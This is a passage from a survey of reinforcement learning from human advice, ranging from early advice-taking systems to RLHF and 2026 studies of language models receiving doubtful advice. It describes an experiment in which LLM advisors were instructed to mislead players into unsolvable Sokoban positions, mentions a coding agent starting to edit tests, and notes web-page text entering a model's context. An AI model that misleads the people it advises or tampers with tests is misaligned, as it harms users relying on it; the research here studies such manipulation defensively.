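The full algorithm also assumes that each state has a single best action, so a vote for one move counts against the others. If north has two net votes and the three other moves have none, north scores 0.64 and each of the others 0.04. The probability that north is best is its score divided by the total, 0.64 / 0.76, or 0.84.

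The agent multiplies the probabilities from the labels by its own, which it estimates from rewards. Suppose it is choosing between north and east. If its experience gives odds of 9 to 1 for east and the labels give odds of 16 to 1 for north, the combined odds are 16 to 9 for north. The labels never expire, but the agent leans towards east once its experience alone makes it more than about 94% confident in east.

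Griffith and colleagues used a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger to compare the algorithm with three methods that turn labels into numerical bonuses. With a correct label after every move, the algorithm learned fastest in both games. When the teacher labelled half of the moves and was right 80% of the time, it was still the best in Frogger, but one of the bonus methods beat it in Pac-Man. Its main advantage was that it needed less tuning. In a larger version of Frogger, the bonus methods had almost no effect with their settings from the small version, while the algorithm still benefited from the labels.

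The designer has to estimate C, the probability that a label is correct. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, it learned little faster than without labels. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these tests, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. At C = 1, a single "wrong" label reduces an action's probability to 0, so one mistaken label can rule out a good action until another label offsets it.

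The method assumes that the teacher knows the right answer and that random noise corrupts some of the labels. This suits occasional slips, but a teacher who sincerely believes that the robot needs the useless key will make the same mistake every time. After five such labels, the odds in favour of the key are 1,024 to 1. Repetition also makes the learner more confident in consistent errors that come from a misreading or an adversary.

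### Attaching uncertainty to each piece of advice

An advisor may know one part of a building well and another part hardly at all, which a single number for the advisor can't express. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) attaches a degree of uncertainty to each piece of advice. It represents an opinion by three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. An advisor who thinks the chances are even has belief and disbelief of 0.5 each. An advisor who has no idea has an uncertainty of 1, and the opinion has no effect.

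One example uses a four-by-four frozen lake with holes in the ice. The advisor rates squares from −2 to 2, and the program assigns each rating an uncertainty that increases with the advisor's distance from the square. Suppose the advisor gives a hole the lowest rating from three squares away, half the maximum distance. The program assigns 0.5 to uncertainty and the remaining 0.5 to disbelief. Before training, an agent on a neighbouring square moves in each direction with probability 0.25. The advice lowers the probability of stepping into the hole to 0.14, or 0.16 after the program rescales the four probabilities to add up to 1. The same rating from five squares away lowers it only to 0.22 before rescaling.

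Dagenais and David tested their method on a lake of 12 by 12 squares, where an agent earns 1 point each time it reaches the goal. Over 10,000 episodes, an agent without advice earned 607 points on average. With advice about 10% of the squares from a person who could see the map, it earned 8,908 points at an uncertainty of 0, 4,727 at 0.4 and 1,908 at 0.8. They conclude that even uncertain advice helps. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025), they apply the method to software engineering and argue that early, uncertain advice may be more useful than certain advice that arrives late.

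But the advice was equally good at every level of uncertainty, and only the weight the agent gave it changed. The experiments therefore measure how much a learner loses by distrusting good advice, but not how much it gains by distrusting bad advice. The method also depends on the stated uncertainty being accurate. With an uncertainty of 0 and the lowest rating, the probability of the move becomes 0, so a confident but false warning stops the agent from ever making that move. Dagenais and David mention a system by Guo and colleagues (2022) in which the agent forms its own opinion of each human trainer and updates it after using the trainer's feedback.

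### Letting results decide whether to follow advice

PIES reduces the influence of advice on a fixed schedule, and choosing a good schedule requires knowing beforehand whether the advice is good. In *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) let the agent learn this from experience. Before each episode, the agent chooses between a policy learned from the task's reward and one learned from the advisor's reward. An ordinary bandit algorithm assumes that each option's average reward stays the same, which is false here because the agent's own policy starts badly and improves with practice.

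In a simple test, one option always gave an average reward of 0.5. The other started at 0 and rose by 0.01 each time it was chosen, up to a ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.95, always choosing the improving option gives a total reward of about 900 over 1,000 choices, compared with 500 for the steady one. A standard method, which mostly repeats whatever has worked best so far, always settled on the steady option.

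Satsangi and Behboudian propose three versions of PIES. Before each episode, Lazy PIES chooses between the advice and the agent's own policy with equal probability. Once the agent's own policy has the better average result, it drops the advice permanently. UCB-PIES forecasts how each policy's results will develop, assuming that they never get worse with practice. It adds a bonus to the forecast of the policy it has tried less, then follows the policy with the higher total. Racing PIES also chooses with equal probability, but it drops the advice only when the optimistic forecast for the advice is below the pessimistic forecast for the agent's own policy.

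The main test was a 20-by-20 grid where the learner earned 100 points for reaching the goal in the opposite corner and lost 0.1 points for each move. The advisor gave 0.1 points for each recommended move.

| Advice | Where it leads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good: go east or south | To the goal | All three versions learned faster than an agent without advice |
| Friendly but suboptimal: go east | To a nearer corner that pays 5 points and ends the episode | The standard method kept following the advice. UCB-PIES found the best policy almost as fast as an agent without advice, and Racing PIES took longer |
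| Adversarial: go west or north | Away from the goal | All three versions recovered, and Lazy PIES dropped the advice from the start |

Like the advice to fetch the useless key, the friendly advice gives enough reward to keep the learner from looking further, which makes it the most informative test. The agent recovered because its own learner began with high Q-values, which made it explore widely enough to find the far corner without help. The bandit can only return control to that learner, so if the learner would never have found the goal alone, Satsangi and Behboudian's method has nothing better to switch to.

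### What good advice can gain and bad advice can cost

A learner wastes effort by checking good advice, but it can lose much more by following bad advice unchecked. Golowich and Moitra (2021) analyse this tradeoff mathematically in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* Their advice is a table of predicted Q-values, and they measure *regret*, the reward a learner loses during training compared with following the best policy throughout.

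Accurate predictions aren't always useful. Suppose a learner has 100 actions, one with a reward of 1 and the rest with a reward of 0.995. Predicting 0.995 for every action is exactly right for 99 of them but doesn't show which action is best. Regret still scales with the number of actions divided by the gap between the rewards, or 100 / 0.005 = 20,000, ignoring constant factors. If the predictions are right except that they overrate one bad action, regret falls to about 1 / 0.005 = 200, because the learner only has to discover that one mistake.

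The predictions help if they do not underrate the best action in any state, though a weaker version of this condition allows small errors. The regret then depends mainly on how many actions the predictions overrate, rather than on the total number of states and actions. This fits Wiewiora's finding that an unsure advisor should guess too high.

Golowich and Moitra's algorithm also limits the damage when the condition fails. In the simplest case, with a single state, it works as follows.

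1. For a fraction λ of the training steps, the learner explores without following the predictions.
2. It keeps a lowest and a highest plausible value for each action, based on the rewards it has seen.
3. After the exploration phase, it takes the action with the highest prediction, but first moves any prediction outside the plausible range to the nearest end of that range.

If the prediction for an action is 0.9 and the data put its value between 0.4 and 0.6, the learner uses 0.6. The exploration phase matters when the prediction for the best action is too low, because without exploration the learner might take the second-best action forever.

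The table shows the regret bounds for 100 actions and a million steps, again without constant and logarithmic factors. "Good" predictions here are ones that do not overrate any bad action or underrate the best one.

| Fraction of steps spent exploring (λ) | Good predictions | Arbitrarily bad predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (predictions ignored) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.25 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

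With λ = 0.01, the learner can cut its regret to a tenth but risks increasing it tenfold. With λ = 0.25, it can halve its regret but risks doubling it. A designer who trusts the advisor should explore less. The soccer penalties, the schedule in PIES and the value of C all involve a similar bet, but most of them don't limit the possible loss.

In tasks with many states, prediction errors build up from one step to the next, so each state needs its own exploration phase. Golowich and Moitra prove similar bounds for that case, but the general bounds contain the fifth power of the episode length. For the robot's 12-move route, that factor alone is about 250,000. The theory therefore helps explain how the trade-off works but is a poor source of numbers for a real task.

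### When the reward is the mistake

In nearly all of this work, the learner follows the reward when it conflicts with advice. The case for this rule is strong when the reward is right, because reward depends on what actually happened, while an advisor only predicts what will happen. A learner that follows the reward can recover from bad advice and can also surpass a good advisor, as the Pac-Man students did when they outplayed their teachers. The proofs depend on the rule too, because the best policy is defined only with respect to a fixed reward.

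But the people who write rewards leave things out. Suppose a robot's owner has just varnished the square halfway between the robot's start and the key, and tells the robot, "Keep off the varnish." Walking around it adds two moves, which lowers the value of the trip from 31.4 to 25.4. The reward includes no penalty for stepping on varnish. A learner that can drop advice will eventually try the varnished square, find that the route is worth more and ignore the owner from then on. Giving the warning through potential-based shaping would not help, because policy invariance guarantees that the warning cannot change which route is best.

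The robot has treated a statement about what its owner wants as a prediction about reward. "You need the key" is a claim about how to reach the goal, and the robot can learn that it is false by walking through an unlocked door and getting the reward. "Keep off the varnish" adds a requirement to the goal. If the reward function ignores varnish, no number of trials will provide evidence against that advice. The wording doesn't always show whether advice is about how to reach the goal or what the goal includes, and none of the learners in the table tries to find out.

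*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, which the agent should interpret in the context where the designer wrote it. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and her training maps have none. When the robot meets lava, her reward, taken literally, gives it no reason to go around.

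Their agent instead asks which true goals could have led Alice to write this reward. It assumes that a designer is likely to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training world:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. The number β represents how good the agent assumes the designer is at writing rewards. The training maps contain no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava explains Alice's choice as well as one that ignores it.

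Suppose the direct route crosses two squares of lava, and the detour loses 4 more points before counting the lava. The agent considers −5, 0 and +5 points per lava square equally likely. The average is 0, so an agent that plans with the average walks straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. It then counts the two lava squares as −10 points and takes the detour.

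In their simulations, this agent entered lava substantially less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also worked when the agent had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both agents did worse when Alice had defined the reward in terms of a program that sorts terrain into dirt, grass and target. The literal agent did worse because the program sometimes labelled lava as the target. The other agent had a harder inference to make because it worked from terrain the program had already sorted.

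Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a drawback of their method: a cautious agent avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure in which the system queries the user about the states it is most uncertain of. Here advice would serve a different purpose than it does in the table. A sentence such as "lava is dangerous" or "gold is good" would specify which reward the agent should pursue, and experience with the old reward could not cancel it.

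There are good arguments against giving advice that much authority. If advice can change the goal, a false or hostile advisor can do lasting damage, since no later reward would expose the mistake. The agent would also need a model of the mistakes people make when they give advice, as well as when they write rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model is simple, and they acknowledge that it does not cover systematic bias in the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the further assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. An owner who has never considered whether a scratched floor matters more than a late delivery may not have a true reward.

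### Advice about prohibited acts

When advice forbids an action, letting the learner test it can cause the harm the advisor wanted to prevent. R-max, for example, eventually tests every hole it can reach. Making advice fade over time doesn't solve this, because correct warnings fade too.

A penalty in the reward keeps the warning in force but lets the agent break it when the gain is larger than the penalty. In the nail room, the agent loses 10 points for stepping on a nail and 1 for each move, so an agent that learns properly will step on a nail to save 12 moves. That is reasonable for a nail, but if the agent might step on a person's foot instead, the designer would have to guess a penalty large enough to outweigh every shortcut the agent might find.

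With a constraint, such as a shield, the designer doesn't have to guess how large the penalty for breaking a rule should be, but the learner can never find out that the rule is wrong. Constraints therefore suit advice about serious or irreversible harm, stated in terms that a program can check reliably, from someone with the authority to set limits. Most advice doesn't meet those conditions, and the learner should be free to overrule advice about the best way to do the task.

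A person can still correct a constraint that the learner cannot lift. The program could record each time the shield blocked the move that the learner's Q-values ranked highest. If the robot kept trying to go through the doorway without the key, the record would give the owner a reason to check whether the door was locked.

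## Whether this work anticipated instructing agents in language

People now instruct agents built on language models in ordinary English. They type a request, watch the agent work and interrupt it when it goes wrong. Researchers who studied advice anticipated this in the sense that they stated much of the same problem. But their mechanism was different, and the citations show little influence on the people who built today's systems.

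### Advice in natural terms

Maclin and Shavlik wanted a learner to accept advice "at any time and in a natural manner" from someone who watches it and occasionally makes a suggestion. A programmer who supervises a coding agent does much the same, for example by typing "leave the tests alone" when the agent starts to edit them. The programmer doesn't need to see or change the model's weights, and usually can't, which meets McCarthy's condition that a teacher should need little or no knowledge of how the program works.

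In 1996, however, the "natural manner" meant writing advice in a small programming language. The 2004 project on English advice also tested its KeepAway players only with rules written in code.

Fasel, Quinlan and Stone (2009), in *A Task Specification Language for Bootstrap Learning*, had a still more ambitious goal. They wanted people with no training in machine learning to teach one agent many tasks through a natural interface, and they cited Maclin and Shavlik's work as an earlier way of instructing an agent. They designed a formal language in which a teacher describes a task and can add advice about particular states. The lesson for stacking three blocks in a given order takes 25 lines, whereas a user would now make the same request in one sentence. Nine of the lines list the possible moves, nine list the facts the agent should notice, and one sets a reward of 100 for the right stack.

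The purpose of the advice also differed. Maclin and Shavlik wanted advice to speed up learning on a task that the reward already defined. People who instruct a language model are usually telling it what the task is, as in "Keep off the varnish." So the early researchers anticipated how people would want to talk to agents better than what they would want to say.

### Instructo-Soar

A separate line of research came closer to the way people now talk to agents. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes Instructo-Soar, which learned tasks in a robotic setting from a conversation in English. In the paper's example, the teacher tells the agent to push the green button. The agent has never done this and asks how. The teacher sends it to the grey table and then tells it to move above the button. The agent asks how again, and once told to raise its arm, it works out the rest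 of that step. The teacher then tells it to move down and says the task is finished, and the agent has learned what "push the green button" means.

Instructo-Soar learned by trying to explain to itself how each instruction helped with the task, rather than by trial and error. It kept what the explanation showed to be general. When an explanation had a gap, the agent could wait for more information, guess the missing piece, ask the teacher, or fall back on a weaker way of learning. In one example, the teacher tells it never to grasp red blocks. It asks why not, and learns that red blocks are explosive. The reason is more useful than the prohibition alone because it could also apply to actions the teacher hasn't mentioned.

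Huffman and Laird put much of their effort into letting teachers teach as they liked. A teacher could name a task the agent didn't know, or skip steps, and the agent would ask about whatever was missing. They calculated that a procedure of six basic actions can be taught through more than 100 different sequences of instructions, and one of seven actions through more than 400. They found that teachers often talk about situations that have not arisen yet. In a record of a student learning to use a flight simulator, 119 of 508 instructions were of this kind. Instructo-Soar could therefore store instructions such as "If the light is off, then turn it on" for later use.

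But the teacher could speak only when the agent got stuck and asked. Huffman and Laird explain that an interruption may change the agent's knowledge in a way that invalidates its current reasoning. They also point out that an agent never gets stuck when it does a task correctly but inefficiently. For example, the robot that fetches a useless key would never ask about the door.

In the mid-1990s, one system let a person interrupt the learner, but only in code. Huffman and Laird's system held a conversation in English but did not allow interruptions. Neither could handle English in general. Huffman and Laird used fairly standard language processing that covered enough sentences to show the agent's other abilities, and they said it was not their focus.

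### How a current agent takes an instruction

In Maclin and Shavlik's system, a compiler turned a rule into new units of the network, and reward then adjusted their weights. An instruction to a language-model agent stays text. The model writes one small piece of text, a *token*, at a time, and calculates each token from its *context*, which is everything it has read and written so far. Putting "get the key before you go to the door" into the context changes the result of that calculation without changing any weights.

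The model follows the instruction because of earlier training. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented the method that made this approach standard. The work started from GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text and so might answer a request with more requests of the same kind.

1. **Examples.** Contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the model learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 requests.
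2. **Comparisons.** Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. If it scores two answers 2 and 1, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The first model wrote new answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

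People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Developers still combine examples with reinforcement learning, but they have changed where the reward comes from. Other models now supply many of the comparisons, and some methods learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. For tasks such as programming and mathematics, a program can check the result, and the model is rewarded for solving the problem.

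Reward therefore comes in at a different point than it did in the advice research. It teaches the model to follow instructions in general, and usually has no effect on a particular instruction that a user writes later. Suppose the owner of the key-and-door robot writes that the door is locked when it isn't. A language-model agent may notice that the door is open and walk through, because its observations also enter its context. If it doesn't notice, the sentence keeps the same influence until somebody edits it, as a false premise would in McCarthy's Advice Taker.

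One exception is GEPA, a program that tries out written instructions, has a language model reflect on the results and rewrites the instructions. *ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on a test of using software tools. The refined instructions raised the success rate from 57.8% to 59.4% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 54.9% to 58.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. But on four other benchmarks, the same instructions lowered the average from 74.5 to 72.3 for Gemini and from 70.4 to 68.2 for Claude.

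McCarthy argued that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. Language models reversed this order by first learning from enormous amounts of text, which made them capable of being told things.

### What the citations show

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) acknowledge McCarthy most plainly, beginning *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* with the Advice Taker. They name formal notation as a major obstacle to giving a system explicit knowledge to reason with, so they left the facts and rules in English. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on artificial examples of such reasoning. The resulting models, called RuleTakers, reached 99% accuracy, and still scored above 95% on questions that needed longer chains of steps than any in training.

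McCarthy's trip to the airport is a chain of this kind, and a RuleTaker could in principle take its premises as plain sentences. But it would not use rules that guarantee the conclusion, so its reasoning can be wrong as well as its premises. Clark and colleagues call their models "soft theorem provers" and say that the models may have learned only to emulate reasoning. They pursued McCarthy's goal without using his method, and they studied how a system answers questions, not how it acts.

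Maclin and Shavlik's work is cited mostly in papers on how people can teach reinforcement learners. Najar and Chetouani list it in their survey alongside research on turning English commands into robot programs. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), on instructions and descriptions, cites the 2004 KeepAway project. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) cites both Maclin and Shavlik's 1996 paper and the instruction training of Ouyang and colleagues. Some researchers evidently know both literatures, but that isn't evidence that the older one shaped the newer one, since a paper can cite unrelated works.

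Papers on instruction following tend to give a different history. *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts with SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1971 program, which used handwritten rules to follow English commands in a simulated world of blocks. The paper then covers statistical methods from around 2010 and deep reinforcement learning, but doesn't mention advice-taking. Several of the statistical methods dealt with route directions. In 2010, for example, Adam Vogel and Dan Jurafsky trained a program to follow directions on a map, rewarding it for staying close to the route the speaker had described. Following the words was the task itself, as it is in instruction training.

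There is one indirect connection. The method of Ouyang and colleagues descends from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in which people compared short clips of an agent's behaviour. That paper cites earlier experiments by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, in which people trained agents through praise or criticism. Stone also worked on the 2004 KeepAway project. But praise and criticism count as advice only under the broadest definitions.

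### Language models as receivers of doubtful advice

Researchers are again asking what to do with advice that may be wrong, this time when a language model receives it. Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares but cannot pull them, so a box in the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable.

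They made ten puzzles with two boxes each and allowed twice as many moves as the shortest solution. One language model played while another advised it in English. The advisor had the correct solution and instructions either to help the player or to make it fail. It sent a message at the start and at each stage of the plan, and could step in when the player departed from it. Five models took turns in both roles. In one version, the player knew only that the plans might or might not be useful. In another, it was also warned that the advisor might be trying to mislead it.

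On average, the players solved 72% of the puzzles on their own, 88% with a helpful advisor and 37% with a malicious one. The table also gives a score for *vigilance*, from −1 to 1. A game counts +1 if the player solves the puzzle with good advice or despite bad advice, and −1 if the player fails. The score is the average over games in which the advice could have made a difference.

| Player | Solved alone | Vigilance without a warning | Vigilance with a warning |
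|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.760 | 0.960 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.418 | −0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.029 | 0.629 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.070 | −0.056 |

GPT-5 could solve every puzzle, so its scores translate directly into results. It solved 44 of 50 games against malicious advisors, and 49 after a warning. Grok 4 Fast was almost as good at the game but ranked last for vigilance. The warning helped Gemini a lot but did very little for DeepSeek and Claude.

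Players used more tokens when they resisted bad advice than when they worked alone. When they failed a puzzle that they could solve alone, they usually used fewer, which suggests that they accepted the advisor's plan instead of working out their own. The experiment doesn't show that more reasoning would have prevented these failures.

All five models date from 2025 and have successors, and ten small puzzles is a small sample. The design also gave the players little chance to learn from experience, as a reinforcement learner does. The soccer players with reversed tips had thousands of games to find out that the tips were bad, whereas a Sokoban player gets one attempt and is not trained between puzzles. The most effective malicious advice led the player into an unsolvable position, so evidence against the advisor came too late to use.

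### Training the advisor instead

Agrawal and colleagues do the opposite and correct the advisor. Their receiver is a large commercial model whose weights they cannot change. The advisor is Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model from Alibaba. Before each of the receiver's responses, the advisor either writes advice or stays silent.

Part of the training is reinforcement learning on the outcome. The system attempts the same task several times, and the advisor becomes more likely to repeat what it wrote in attempts that scored above the average. The scores don't show which piece of advice made the difference, so another model reads the record of each imperfect attempt and proposes corrections, and the advisor learns from a selection of them.

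The selection matters because some correct advice is useless. In their example, the receiver searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number when it books. Telling it to look up the number fixes this. More detail on how to search for flights doesn't change what the receiver does, but learning from that advice can still alter the advice given elsewhere.

To tell them apart, the advisor estimates how likely the receiver's recorded response was with and without the advice in the context. If the advice doubles the estimated probability of every token, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69 per token. The system keeps the correction if the size of the score, positive or negative, exceeds 95% of the scores produced by irrelevant advice from other tasks. It also keeps corrections for moments when the advisor stayed silent and should have spoken.

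These are the success rates on 320 held-out tasks that require calling software tools:

| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| A second copy of the receiving model | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on outcomes only | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on outcomes and selected corrections | 67.8% | 63.1% |

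With the same number of corrections picked at random, the results were 62.9% and 60.6%, so most of the extra gain came from choosing the right ones. The trained advisors also helped on four benchmarks they had not trained on, by an average of 2.7 points for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude. An advisor trained with one company's model still helped the other company's model, though less than an advisor trained for that model.

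A capable advisor can still do harm. On one of those benchmarks, a set of customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, Gemini succeeded 91.5% of the time alone and 83.6% of the time with a second copy of itself as advisor. Following the advice evidently made it fail tasks it would otherwise have completed. The small model that advised at every step in BabyAI did similar harm.

Neither of the 2026 papers draws on the earlier research on advice-taking. Robinson and colleagues cite psychology and work on persuasion, and Agrawal and colleagues discuss recent methods for steering language models.

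### How much credit the early work deserves

In hindsight, it is easy to overrate how far this work anticipated instructing agents in language. The wish to tell machines things in plain language is old and obvious, and SHRDLU partly allowed it 25 years before Maclin and Shavlik's 1996 paper. The hard part was grounding ordinary English in any setting, and the advice researchers mostly worked around it. Training on text at a scale that none of their systems pointed towards solved this problem. Their main remedy for bad advice was a reward and many repetitions, which doesn't help someone who asks an agent to do a job once.

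The case that these researchers anticipated instructing agents in language rests on how they treated advice once a system had received it. They saw that a system that can take advice also needs grounds for overruling it. They built learners that could overrule advice, and some tested those learners with advice they knew to be bad. The case isn't weaker because later researchers didn't cite this work. If people who hadn't read it also came to ask when an agent should overrule advice, the question was probably a real one.

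Their designs also had an advantage over current agents. The task came as a reward and the advice as rules or formulas, so the learner never had to tell them apart. A language model receives its user's request, a colleague's tip and the text of a web page all as words in its context. It should normally carry out the request and treat the other two as claims that may be wrong. Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained a model to rank its sources, with the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above text returned by tools. This restores some of the old separation, but it ranks advice by its source, not by how well it has worked.
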